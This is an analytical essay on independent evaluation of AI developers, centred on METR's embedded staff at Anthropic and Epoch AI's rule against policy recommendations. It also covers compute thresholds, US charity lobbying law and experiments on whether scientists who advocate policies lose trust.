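On October 15 Anthropic said it had begun to do this with METR. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the right to use internal tools. Anthropic's own risk assessment team has only slightly more access, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to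 redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

A month earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum had published its open letter on the minimum conditions for embedding, which more than 100 people signed. Besides the rules on ownership and payment, it asks developers to accept the following:

- **Several evaluators.** A developer should embed organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
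- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board.
- **Limited redaction.** A developer may remove information only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- **No retaliation.** A developer should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them.
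- **Equal access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, apart from protected customer data, and should be able to talk to staff alone.

Anthropic's arrangement nearly meets the condition on access and partly meets the one on having several evaluators. The condition on redaction is harder to judge. In the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the Forum would allow. But a company could probably defend most of the same redactions as protecting its intellectual property, so the Forum's wording might have made very little difference.

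A rule that made redactions expire would help more. The Forum would limit how long a developer can spend on redacting, but the removed material could stay secret forever. AI training methods go out of date quickly, and details that could help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year or two. If Anthropic had to restore those details then, outsiders could check METR's judgement properly, though late, and METR would know from the start that its judgement would be checked.

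Access by itself doesn't make a finding reliable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Work that depends on a developer's access is particularly hard to repeat. Another laboratory can rerun a public benchmark, but it can't repeat the October 2026 interviews with the same 15 people at Anthropic under the same conditions.

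### Whether an invited guest can be a check

Gyges argued in a September essay that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, whatever it is allowed to see. Anthropic has since given METR the right to publish without a veto, but most of the essay's objections still apply.

Most importantly, Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR's staff know it. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, and bankers who break the law may go to prison, but METR has no comparable powers over Anthropic. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers of oversight. A reader of METR's newsletter reached a similar view after the May report: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

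This may be less true than it was in May. A company could leave the pilot without anyone knowing, but Anthropic has publicly announced its arrangement with METR. It has also joined other companies in a pledge to the White House to work with outside evaluators. If METR's six employees suddenly went home after an unwelcome report, journalists would ask why. Quieter pressure, such as refusing more requests or answering them slowly, would be harder to spot.

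Gyges also objects that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the November assessment and interviewed only about 15 of the company's employees. A few good researchers with the right data can still estimate whether a company's models are improving faster, but they can't check that thousands of people are following safety rules every day, which is closer to what a bank supervisor does.

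Gyges considers METR's social ties to Anthropic the most serious problem. Embedding could strengthen those ties, since evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months will make friends there. Bank regulators often rotate their examiners to limit the same risk, but METR would struggle to do that with so few staff. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questioned whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

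METR accepts some of this. It has previously said that it doesn't claim to audit companies or hold them to account, so part of Gyges' objection is to Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors. The Forum likewise describes embedding as an addition to wider oversight, and also asks developers to give independent researchers more access.

METR can also cite its past reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and said Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but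 thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would not have written either of these. But both times METR disagreed only with Anthropic's reasoning, not with its basic claim that the risk was low. That may be because Anthropic was right. The scrutiny was also limited, since METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of its report.

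Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) replies in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to be true or false. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Outsiders would have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult questions, because they could assess the evidence themselves. They could also tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

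This would answer much of Gyges' objection. If the evidence is public, METR's friendships matter less, because others could challenge a biased reading. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal. The November assessment, six weeks after Cotra's essay, did not, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

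### Finding out without the developer's goodwill

Researchers can learn some things about a developer without asking it. Epoch AI tracks large data centres using information that anyone can obtain. Satellite images show how far construction has got, and the cooling equipment outside a building indicates roughly how much power the computers inside will use. Permits and company announcements provide some of the other details. Epoch AI can estimate from the power supply how much computing a company will have and when.

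No developer can withdraw Epoch AI's access to satellite images or redact the results, and Epoch AI can publish everything, including its methods. It can also compare companies, which METR avoided in May. But satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and it had the company's own figures on how much computing power went into each kind of training. An outsider could estimate the total, with a wide margin of error, but not how Anthropic divided it. Satellite images also don't show how a model behaves or whether the company monitors it.

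AVERI has tried a double-blind test of a Google model, in which the developer doesn't see the evaluator's questions and the evaluator doesn't see the model's inner workings. One way to arrange this is to run the model and the questions on hardware that keeps the data encrypted even from the computer's owner, so that neither side has to rely on the other's promise of secrecy.

This would let Epoch AI test closed models on FrontierMath without showing the problems to the companies that host the models. The developer could also let outsiders test an unreleased model with less fear of a leak.

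The developer still has to agree to the test, and it may want a say over when the results come out. The evaluator also needs a way to confirm that it is testing the same model that the company uses or sells. Even a perfect double-blind test only shows how a model responds to a set of questions. METR would have learned very little from one about why Anthropic's research had accelerated, since that evidence was in training records and in what the staff knew.

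A law can make the developer's consent unnecessary, and the European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can request access to the model and its source code. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules with fines.

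The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is weaker on this point. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but they are exempt if, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they looked for an evaluator and couldn't find one. They also choose the evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

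California relies more on disclosure. A 2025 law requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from models during internal use, a period that tests of finished models miss. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and the law gives outside evaluators no right of access to check them. California's new scheme for designating evaluators doesn't change that, because using a designated evaluator is voluntary.

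In principle, legal powers can reveal more than satellites or double-blind tests can, including training records, internal monitoring and what employees say under questioning. A regulator also wouldn't have to be polite to a developer to keep its access. Mowshowitz recommended that the US Congress subpoena the full METR report.

Much of this information would never reach the public, though. The AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, so a regulator who saw everything METR saw might still be unable to publish more than METR did. But a second group, which Anthropic had not invited, would have checked METR's conclusions against the evidence. Byrne is asking for the same thing on behalf of the Commons committee, but so far only by letter.

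## Informing policy without recommending it

Epoch AI will estimate the effects of a policy but won't recommend one, so governments that use its evidence still have to decide what to do. Its staff may give personal opinions. In the short description of itself that it offers to journalists, Epoch AI states that it takes no policy positions.

Consequences can be hard to distinguish from recommendations, even in the example Epoch AI uses to explain its rule.

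### Reporting on a compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators find it useful because developers can estimate it before they train the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a possible "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

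A fixed training-compute threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep training bigger ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below it roughly as in the past. In the middle scenario, about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 with slower investment and 528 with faster investment.

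The statements below move gradually from reporting to recommending. The first four paraphrase Epoch AI's forecast, and the last comes from a different report.

| Statement | What a reader still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the data with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP. | Whether the number of such models matters |
| If trends continue, more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. | Whether 200 is too many |
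| Regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold. | Which of the two is better |
| The growing count could make the threshold hard to operate within a few years. | How many models a regulator should be able to handle |
| The EU should raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. | Nothing |

The first two statements are clearly reporting. The third is analysis, which Epoch AI's rule explicitly allows, but it leaves out some of the options. A government could also set a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Epoch AI's own model includes figures for this option. In its middle scenario, 11 notable models a year would use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run in 2030.

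A government might even want to lower the compute threshold, because algorithms keep improving and developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. The threshold has to rise to keep the number of regulated models small, but it has to fall to keep covering every model above a given level of ability. An organisation that published only the first of these points would help one side of the debate without recommending anything.

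Whether the fourth statement is true depends on the size of the regulator. Two hundred models might overwhelm an office of 20 people but be manageable for one of 500. Calling the threshold hard to operate therefore assumes that the office will stay small, and its size is a political decision.

The fifth statement breaks the rule if Epoch AI makes it, but not if its director, Jaime Sevilla, does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommended this change, and Sevilla was one of its four authors. They thought the existing threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

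The study came with a note that authorship did not imply endorsement by any author's organisation, so Sevilla followed the rule he published the same year. But he was advising a regulator about training compute, and he runs Epoch AI, a small organisation best known for its data on that subject. Many readers will assume that Epoch AI agrees with him despite the note. Epoch AI could avoid this by asking its director not to make recommendations on subjects it measures, while leaving other staff free to do so. Under that policy, the Commission would have lost the advice of someone who knows the data unusually well.

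### Pielke's four roles for experts

*The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., describes four ways for experts to deal with policy. Suppose a legislator is drafting a law with a compute threshold.

- A **pure scientist** publishes research on computing trends and leaves the legislator to find it.
- A **science arbiter** answers the legislator's factual questions, such as how many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.
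- An **issue advocate** argues for a particular choice, such as 10²⁶.
- An **honest broker** sets out the available choices and what each would do, so that the legislator can choose between them.

Epoch AI is mostly a pure scientist when it maintains public databases and a science arbiter when it consults for the EU AI Office or the British government. Its rule against recommending policy would also let it be an honest broker, since honest brokers don't recommend policy either. The forecast of model counts is only partly an honest broker's work, because it names two options without comparing them.

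Pielke thought the first two roles suit problems where people agree on the goal and the facts are fairly certain. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, and they mainly need to know where it is heading. In a dispute over abortion, more facts are unlikely to produce agreement, because people want different things. AI regulation is closer to the abortion dispute. Some people want to slow AI down, others want to speed it up, and nobody can forecast its effects with much confidence. By Pielke's reasoning, Epoch AI would be more useful to legislators if it compared their options more often.

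Pielke also warned against "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim only to report the science but choose the facts that support a policy they favour. Readers can correct for open advocacy more easily, because they know which way the author leans and can look for what is missing. An organisation that promises neutrality has to look for its own omissions. Epoch AI is quite well placed to do so, because its staff disagree about whether AI progress is good. Someone who wants a stricter law and someone who opposes it could both read a policy analysis before publication, and each would probably notice omissions the other missed.

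### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Some philosophers think that even pure scientists can't keep values out of their work. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

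Epoch AI faces this problem when it lists the models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have used 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. If the developer had actually used 17 trillion tokens, the model would be just above it.

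Developers often don't publish these numbers, so Epoch AI also looked for models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weaker models known to exceed the compute threshold. A high score is useful evidence, but an efficient developer could reach it with less compute.

Suppose the evidence gives a probability p that a model is over the threshold. Let F be the harm done by wrongly listing it, for example by sending a regulator after a small company that has done nothing wrong. Let M be the harm done by wrongly leaving it out, which might allow a dangerous model to escape attention. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from listing the model and p × M from leaving it out, so listing is better when

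p > F / (F + M).

If wrongly omitting a model is nine times as harmful as wrongly listing one, Epoch AI should list any model with more than a 10% chance of being over the threshold, but if wrongly listing one is nine times as harmful, it should list only models with more than a 90% chance. Two researchers who agree about the evidence could therefore publish different lists because they weigh these harms differently.

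Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Epoch AI does something like this in its forecast of model counts, which gives three scenarios with 80% confidence intervals and an interactive tool for exploring the projections. A list could do the same by giving the probability that each model is over the threshold.

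Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% still accepts the claim that the probability is 60%, and has to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. He was right, but much less depends on that decision, because a regulator can allow for the difference between 60% and 65% far more easily than for a model missing from the list.

The philosopher Heather Douglas raised a harder problem for Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists make choices that risk error long before they calculate a probability. In her example, pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers from studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous.

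Epoch AI had to make similar choices in its forecast:

- It counted only notable models. At the time, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of those qualified as notable.
- It counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made the second by training the first further. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models.
- It reduced the investment assumed in the middle and fast scenarios, because the original figures implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030.

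These choices all seem sensible, and Epoch AI explained them. But few legislators will read the explanation, and almost none will redo the forecast with different choices.

Douglas argues that values can properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a conclusion to be true must never count as evidence for it. Epoch AI can meet that standard, and it can also publish its assumptions and check whether its conclusions hold under different ones. The estimate of 200 models by 2030 depends on how much companies invest, but the number grows quickly in all three scenarios. Readers can therefore be much more confident that a fixed threshold will cover far more models than they can be about the number it will cover.

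Epoch AI can't avoid value judgements completely, but it can still decline to choose a policy, and its rule requires only this narrower kind of neutrality.

### What American charities may do

The law doesn't require Epoch AI to be neutral on policy. In early 2025 it became an independent 501(c)(3) organisation, the main category of American charity, to which donations are tax-deductible (Epoch AI, 2026). A 501(c)(3) can recommend policies, and most can also do some lobbying, but they can't support or oppose candidates for office.

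By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR 1.501(h)-1* explains. That phrase is vague, so many charities can choose a test based on spending instead. The tax authority's guidance, the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, sets out the limits in bands. A charity may spend on lobbying each year:

- 20% of its first $500,000 of spending on its charitable purposes
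- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total lobbying limit of $1 million

A charity that spends $10 million a year has a lobbying limit of $650,000. The first three bands allow $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000, and 5% of the remaining $8.5 million adds $425,000. If the charity spends $750,000 on lobbying, it pays a 25% tax on the extra $100,000, or $25,000. A charity that lobbies excessively over a four-year period may lose its tax exemption.

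Epoch AI spent about $5 million in 2025. If all of that counted towards its charitable purposes, it could have spent up to $400,000 on lobbying, a considerable sum for an organisation with 21 full-time staff.

A charity can also influence policy in ways that don't count towards its lobbying limit. Advising an agency on its regulations usually isn't lobbying, because no specific legislation is involved. Nonpartisan research that presents the facts fully and fairly usually isn't lobbying either, even if the researchers reach a conclusion about a bill. Epoch AI could therefore publish a recommended compute threshold every year without using any of its allowance.

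Some donors face tighter restrictions on lobbying than the charities they fund. A private foundation, which typically gets its money from one person, family or company, must pay a tax on any money it spends on lobbying. This makes it harder to raise money for lobbying than for research. But the tax doesn't prevent a nonprofit from recommending policies, so Epoch AI refrains from doing so by choice.

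### Organisations that measure and also recommend

Other measurement organisations have recommended policies. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted responsible scaling policies. As Bas (2023) explained to EU negotiators in *RCG Position Paper*, a developer with such a policy commits to pausing if its models develop particular dangerous abilities. The pause lasts until the developer's protections are good enough. The recommendation fits METR's research well, because the policy can't work unless somebody tests for those abilities.

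METR now reviews risk reports that developers write under such policies. It has some interest in showing that an idea it promoted works, so it might be slow to conclude that the whole approach has failed. It has, however, criticised Anthropic's reasoning in individual reports.

Apollo Research says it engages closely with governments and focuses on policy proposals that are "justifiable" and "derived from our work". It also sells evaluations. Bas cited Apollo Research to support a proposal that a new EU AI Office should coordinate evaluation efforts, a change that could bring evaluators more business.

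AVERI is the most open about campaigning. Brundage wrote that AVERI needs to increase demand for audits without encouraging many poor ones. AVERI wants insurers to consider audits when they set prices, and governments to require audits when they buy AI for areas such as health and defence. One of its donors is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit if more companies wanted audited AI. Brundage named the insurer as a donor, so readers can take the connection into account. No donor provides most of AVERI's money.

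METR, Apollo Research and AVERI all recommend more testing or auditing of AI, as you might expect of organisations that do this work or want it done. They may well be right, but legislators learn little from an evaluator favouring evaluations, and would learn much more if one of these organisations recommended fewer. Legislators should pay more attention to the reasons the organisations give.

How much a recommendation damages credibility also depends on what the organisation measures. Campaigning for audits gives AVERI no obvious reason to favour one developer's model over another's, but readers have more reason to be careful with an AVERI study of whether audits work. If Epoch AI campaigned for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the campaign would affect trust in its main product more directly, because people would wonder whether it had chosen its estimates to support the campaign.

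### Giving advocacy to a separate organisation

An organisation can also do its research through a charity and its campaigning through a legally separate body. The Center for AI Safety, a charity, does research and makes benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions it produced with Scale AI. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4). This kind of nonprofit can lobby without a spending limit if the lobbying serves its social purpose, but donors can't deduct their gifts as charitable donations. The Action Fund's priorities include American chip manufacturing and preventing malicious use of AI.

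The separation makes it easier to keep lobbying money apart from charitable money, but it does much less to separate the two organizations' reputations. The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, identifies the co-sponsor only as the Center for AI Safety. Alexander supported the bill and followed the field closely, so less attentive readers are unlikely to have distinguished the two organizations.

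They also share a leader. Alexander described Dan Hendrycks, the charity's director, as running several lobbying efforts and many research projects while advising Elon Musk's xAI on safety. Someone who distrusts the lobbying or the tie to xAI has little reason to feel reassured just because a different legal entity does the research. A separate advocacy arm would need a different name, different leaders and preferably different donors to protect Epoch AI's credibility, and it would then hardly be part of Epoch AI.

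### Whether Epoch AI's data shaped the law

Epoch AI refuses to make policy recommendations but has plenty of contact with officials. In 2025 it briefed members of the US Congress, congressional staff and the British government's AI directorate. It is harder to tell whether its work has changed a law, and the best place to look for evidence is the 2023 compute thresholds.

The US and the EU both chose such thresholds in late 2023. President Biden's executive order in October set reporting rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, Henshall (2024) quoted Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation as saying that no other database was as exhaustive and rigorous as Epoch AI's. Heim also considered it invaluable to policymakers working on rules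 like these. He knows the subject well, but he was in Epoch AI's founding group and was still affiliated with it, so his praise isn't independent evidence.

In October 2023 Bas, of the advocacy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), urged EU negotiators to adopt a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, citing Epoch AI's finding that only seven models exceeded it. The negotiators chose a threshold ten times as high. Sevilla had been on the board to which RCG's newly formed team reported, though this doesn't show that he had any part in the proposal.

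Other evidence suggests that the choice was fairly rough. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission indicated that the aim was to cover the most advanced models at the time, but that lawmakers had not discussed whether particular models would qualify. If so, they can't have relied heavily on a list of models. Even Erben and colleagues, who included Sevilla and Heim, wrote only that this was "likely" the purpose of the number.

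The influence is easier to see in how the EU applies the law. Erben and colleagues described two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. The other uses the model's parameters and training data, as in the formula above. The study's editors said the group of experts behind it and five related studies also contributed to the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines, published in July 2025, let developers use either a hardware-based or an architecture-based estimate, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). But the Commission kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

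The Commission therefore adopted the measurement methods that Sevilla and his co-authors described, but not the threshold they recommended. This fits the view that measurement can influence policy more easily than advocacy can. It is only one case, though, and the Commission might have arrived at both methods anyway, because they were already well known and OpenAI had used them in a 2018 analysis.

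At most, the evidence supports the claim that Epoch AI helped make compute thresholds practical. A legislator would be reluctant to adopt a threshold without knowing whether it covered five models or 500, and Epoch AI had the best public count. No evidence shows that Epoch AI determined the threshold in either law.

### What others do with the data

Other groups have used Epoch AI's work to argue for quite different policies. RCG wanted a lower threshold than the EU adopted. *Advanced AI*, by the think tank ICFG (now CFG), describes Epoch AI's research on compute trends as one of its two most valuable sources. It proposes that the EU add a higher threshold with stricter rules for the next generations of models. Sevilla and his co-authors would have raised the existing threshold instead.

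Erben and colleagues were trying to focus a regulator on a manageable number of models, but their study has also been used towards a much more ambitious goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international agreement that would stop the development of dangerously advanced AI, and its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adapts the study's list of reasons for using compute thresholds.

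This is a success for Epoch AI in one way, because people who disagree about policy can argue from the same numbers and researchers can build on them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, used Epoch AI's dataset to predict that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that it is "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Such comments are weak evidence, because Epoch AI asked its audience for them and chose which to publish. Some experiments have found that researchers lose trust when they take positions, while others have found no measurable loss.

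But Epoch AI also gives up the chance to say which of these uses is sensible. It can correct an advocate who gets a number wrong, but if an advocate quotes the number correctly and draws a conclusion that everyone on its staff thinks is foolish, it has to stay silent. The people who do speak will often know less about the data, and those with the most money to spend on lobbying will be heard most often.

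Staff can fill some of the gap with personal opinions, but which opinions legislators hear then depends on who chooses to speak and who already has an audience. They are more likely to hear from Sevilla than from a junior researcher who disagrees with him. Epoch AI could give them a fairer picture by publishing the main options for a compute threshold side by side, with the number of models each would cover and the strongest reasons its staff can find for and against it. Its rule already allows this, and an advocate who wanted to cite only the favorable reasons would have to omit the opposing ones on the same page.

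## Experiments on whether taking positions lowers trust in researchers

Epoch AI's rule against policy recommendations is based on the assumption that people believe researchers less once they know what policy the researchers want. Six sets of experiments, with about 19,000 participants in total, are relevant to this assumption. Recommending a policy usually reduced trust in a scientist little or not at all, but showing support for a candidate or party reduced it considerably, mostly among people on the other side.

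### Recommending a policy

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a scientist called Dr. Dave Wilson and showed each of 1,235 Americans his biography and one of six Facebook posts. Jacobs describes the posts in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. The most neutral one reported a recent rise in carbon dioxide. Others discussed the risks of climate change, compared two policies or called for action in general terms. The last two each recommended a specific policy, either limiting emissions from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

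Participants then rated Wilson's credibility, which fell only when he recommended nuclear power. The drop was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, so participants may have objected to the proposal rather than to a scientist making one.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds that taking positions is safe. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 206 saw each post. With groups that size, a comparison of two posts would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of trust only if the loss was at least 0.28 standard deviations, so the researchers could easily have missed a smaller one. The posts were also mild. A co-author wrote in The Conversation (*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*) that participants saw Wilson promoting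 an interview but not the interview itself, and that they rated all his posts as more scientific than political.

The same group then compared popular proposals with unpopular ones in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017). They gave 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Wilson on one of four topics. Some versions only described a danger, while others also made a mild or a controversial proposal. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing and the controversial one was to make everyone get a flu shot each year. The table shows how each proposal changed Wilson's credibility, in standard deviations, compared with the version without a proposal.

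| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.15 | −0.27 (significant) |
| Marijuana | −0.04 | +0.12 |
| Severe weather | +0.20 (significant) | +0.18 (significant) |
| Climate change | +0.20 (significant) | +0.01 |

Only the proposal for compulsory flu shots significantly harmed Wilson's credibility. The controversial proposal for severe weather, restricting building on the coast, also limits people's freedom, but it made Wilson more credible. Beall and colleagues suggest that the results differed because a vaccine mandate affects everyone, while few people own coastal property. If that is right, the people a proposal would burden are the most likely to turn against the researcher. A compute threshold would not directly burden most voters, but it would burden AI developers, and Epoch AI needs developers to take its work seriously too.

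Readers were more likely to think Wilson was trying to persuade them after reading any of the eight proposals, but this didn't generally make him less credible to them. On flu and climate change, people who thought he wanted to persuade the public found him somewhat more credible. Readers found him less credible if they thought he was promoting himself.

*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent Dutch experiment comparing two of Pielke's roles, the science arbiter and the issue advocate. The researchers analysed the answers of 996 adults who had read a professor's article about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version the professor gave only facts, and in the other he told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own.

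Readers rated the advocate slightly higher than the neutral professor, by about 0.18 standard deviations when calculated from the reported p-value. He gained most on how sensitive he seemed, and ratings of his expertise, competence and trustworthiness did not differ significantly from the professor's. The advocate's article was also more personal, so readers may have liked him better for that reason, and its topic, garden plants, is one that few people object to. Even so, people who worried less about climate change tended to rate the advocate lower than the professor, while people who worried more tended to rate him higher.

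### Whether the public wants scientists to advocate

Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021) surveyed the German and US public for *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, reaching about 900 people according to Scientific American. Van Sebille and colleagues report that 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans said climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies.

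These figures show that people don't object in principle to scientists advocating policies. They are less useful for predicting how readers react when a scientist recommends something they dislike, because people answering a general question may well imagine a policy they support.

Cologna and colleagues also found that advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. Advocacy may still be worthwhile for a climate scientist, especially since the advocate also seemed more concerned for society. Looking less objective would do more harm to Epoch AI, since people who disagree about AI use its numbers largely because they think it is neutral.

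### Supporting a candidate or a party

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from the summer of 2021. Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

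Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on being well informed and 0.63 lower on being unbiased. Biden supporters rated it only 0.11 higher on being well informed and not significantly higher on being unbiased. The gap between the two groups' ratings of how well informed *Nature* was grew from 0.39 standard deviations before the endorsement was mentioned to about 1.35 afterwards.

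Averaged across everyone Zhang analysed, the loss on the first measure is about 0.27 standard deviations, less than a third of the loss among Trump supporters. An organisation that wants both parties to use its numbers should therefore look at its least sympathetic readers separately.

The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to request information from *Nature*. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters who hadn't heard about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement did little or nothing to change participants' opinions of the candidates.

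One of Zhang's results is more reassuring. Participants also read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were about as likely to believe in this consensus as those who didn't (a difference of −0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval about −0.16 to +0.06). People can apparently say they trust a source much less without becoming much less likely to believe a particular claim. But most Americans had heard about climate change for years, so one more quotation was unlikely to change their minds. The source might matter more for an unfamiliar number, such as how many AI models will exceed a threshold by 2030.

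Syropoulos and colleagues repeated the basic test with several journals and two elections in *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (2026), which covers three experiments with 6,281 participants. Everyone read a description of a journal, and some also read extracts from its statement about the candidates. Pielke reports in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives but barely changed among liberals. The team had called the effects in its first two experiments small in an article for The Conversation, *When scientific journals take sides during an election*. That fits Zhang's finding that *Nature*'s endorsement lowered trust in the journal far more than trust in American scientists generally.

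Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express political views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics who revealed their politics in posts based on real tweets, and replicated the main results with another 2,000 people. Participants rated a strong Republican 39% less credible than a neutral academic, and a strong Democrat 11% less. Moderates on either side lost less than 10%. Republican participants preferred a moderately Republican academic to a neutral one but lost some confidence in the most conservative academics, so strong views can put off even people who broadly share them.

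Hyde's *Science Shouldn't Be Political* uses *Nature*'s endorsements and experiments like these to argue that scientists should stay out of politics except in rare cases. That is sensible advice about elections, but it goes too far if it covers every policy recommendation, since most of those that Kotcher's group tested did no measurable harm.

In any case, the clearest evidence of damage is about endorsing candidates, which Epoch AI, as a charity, can't do.

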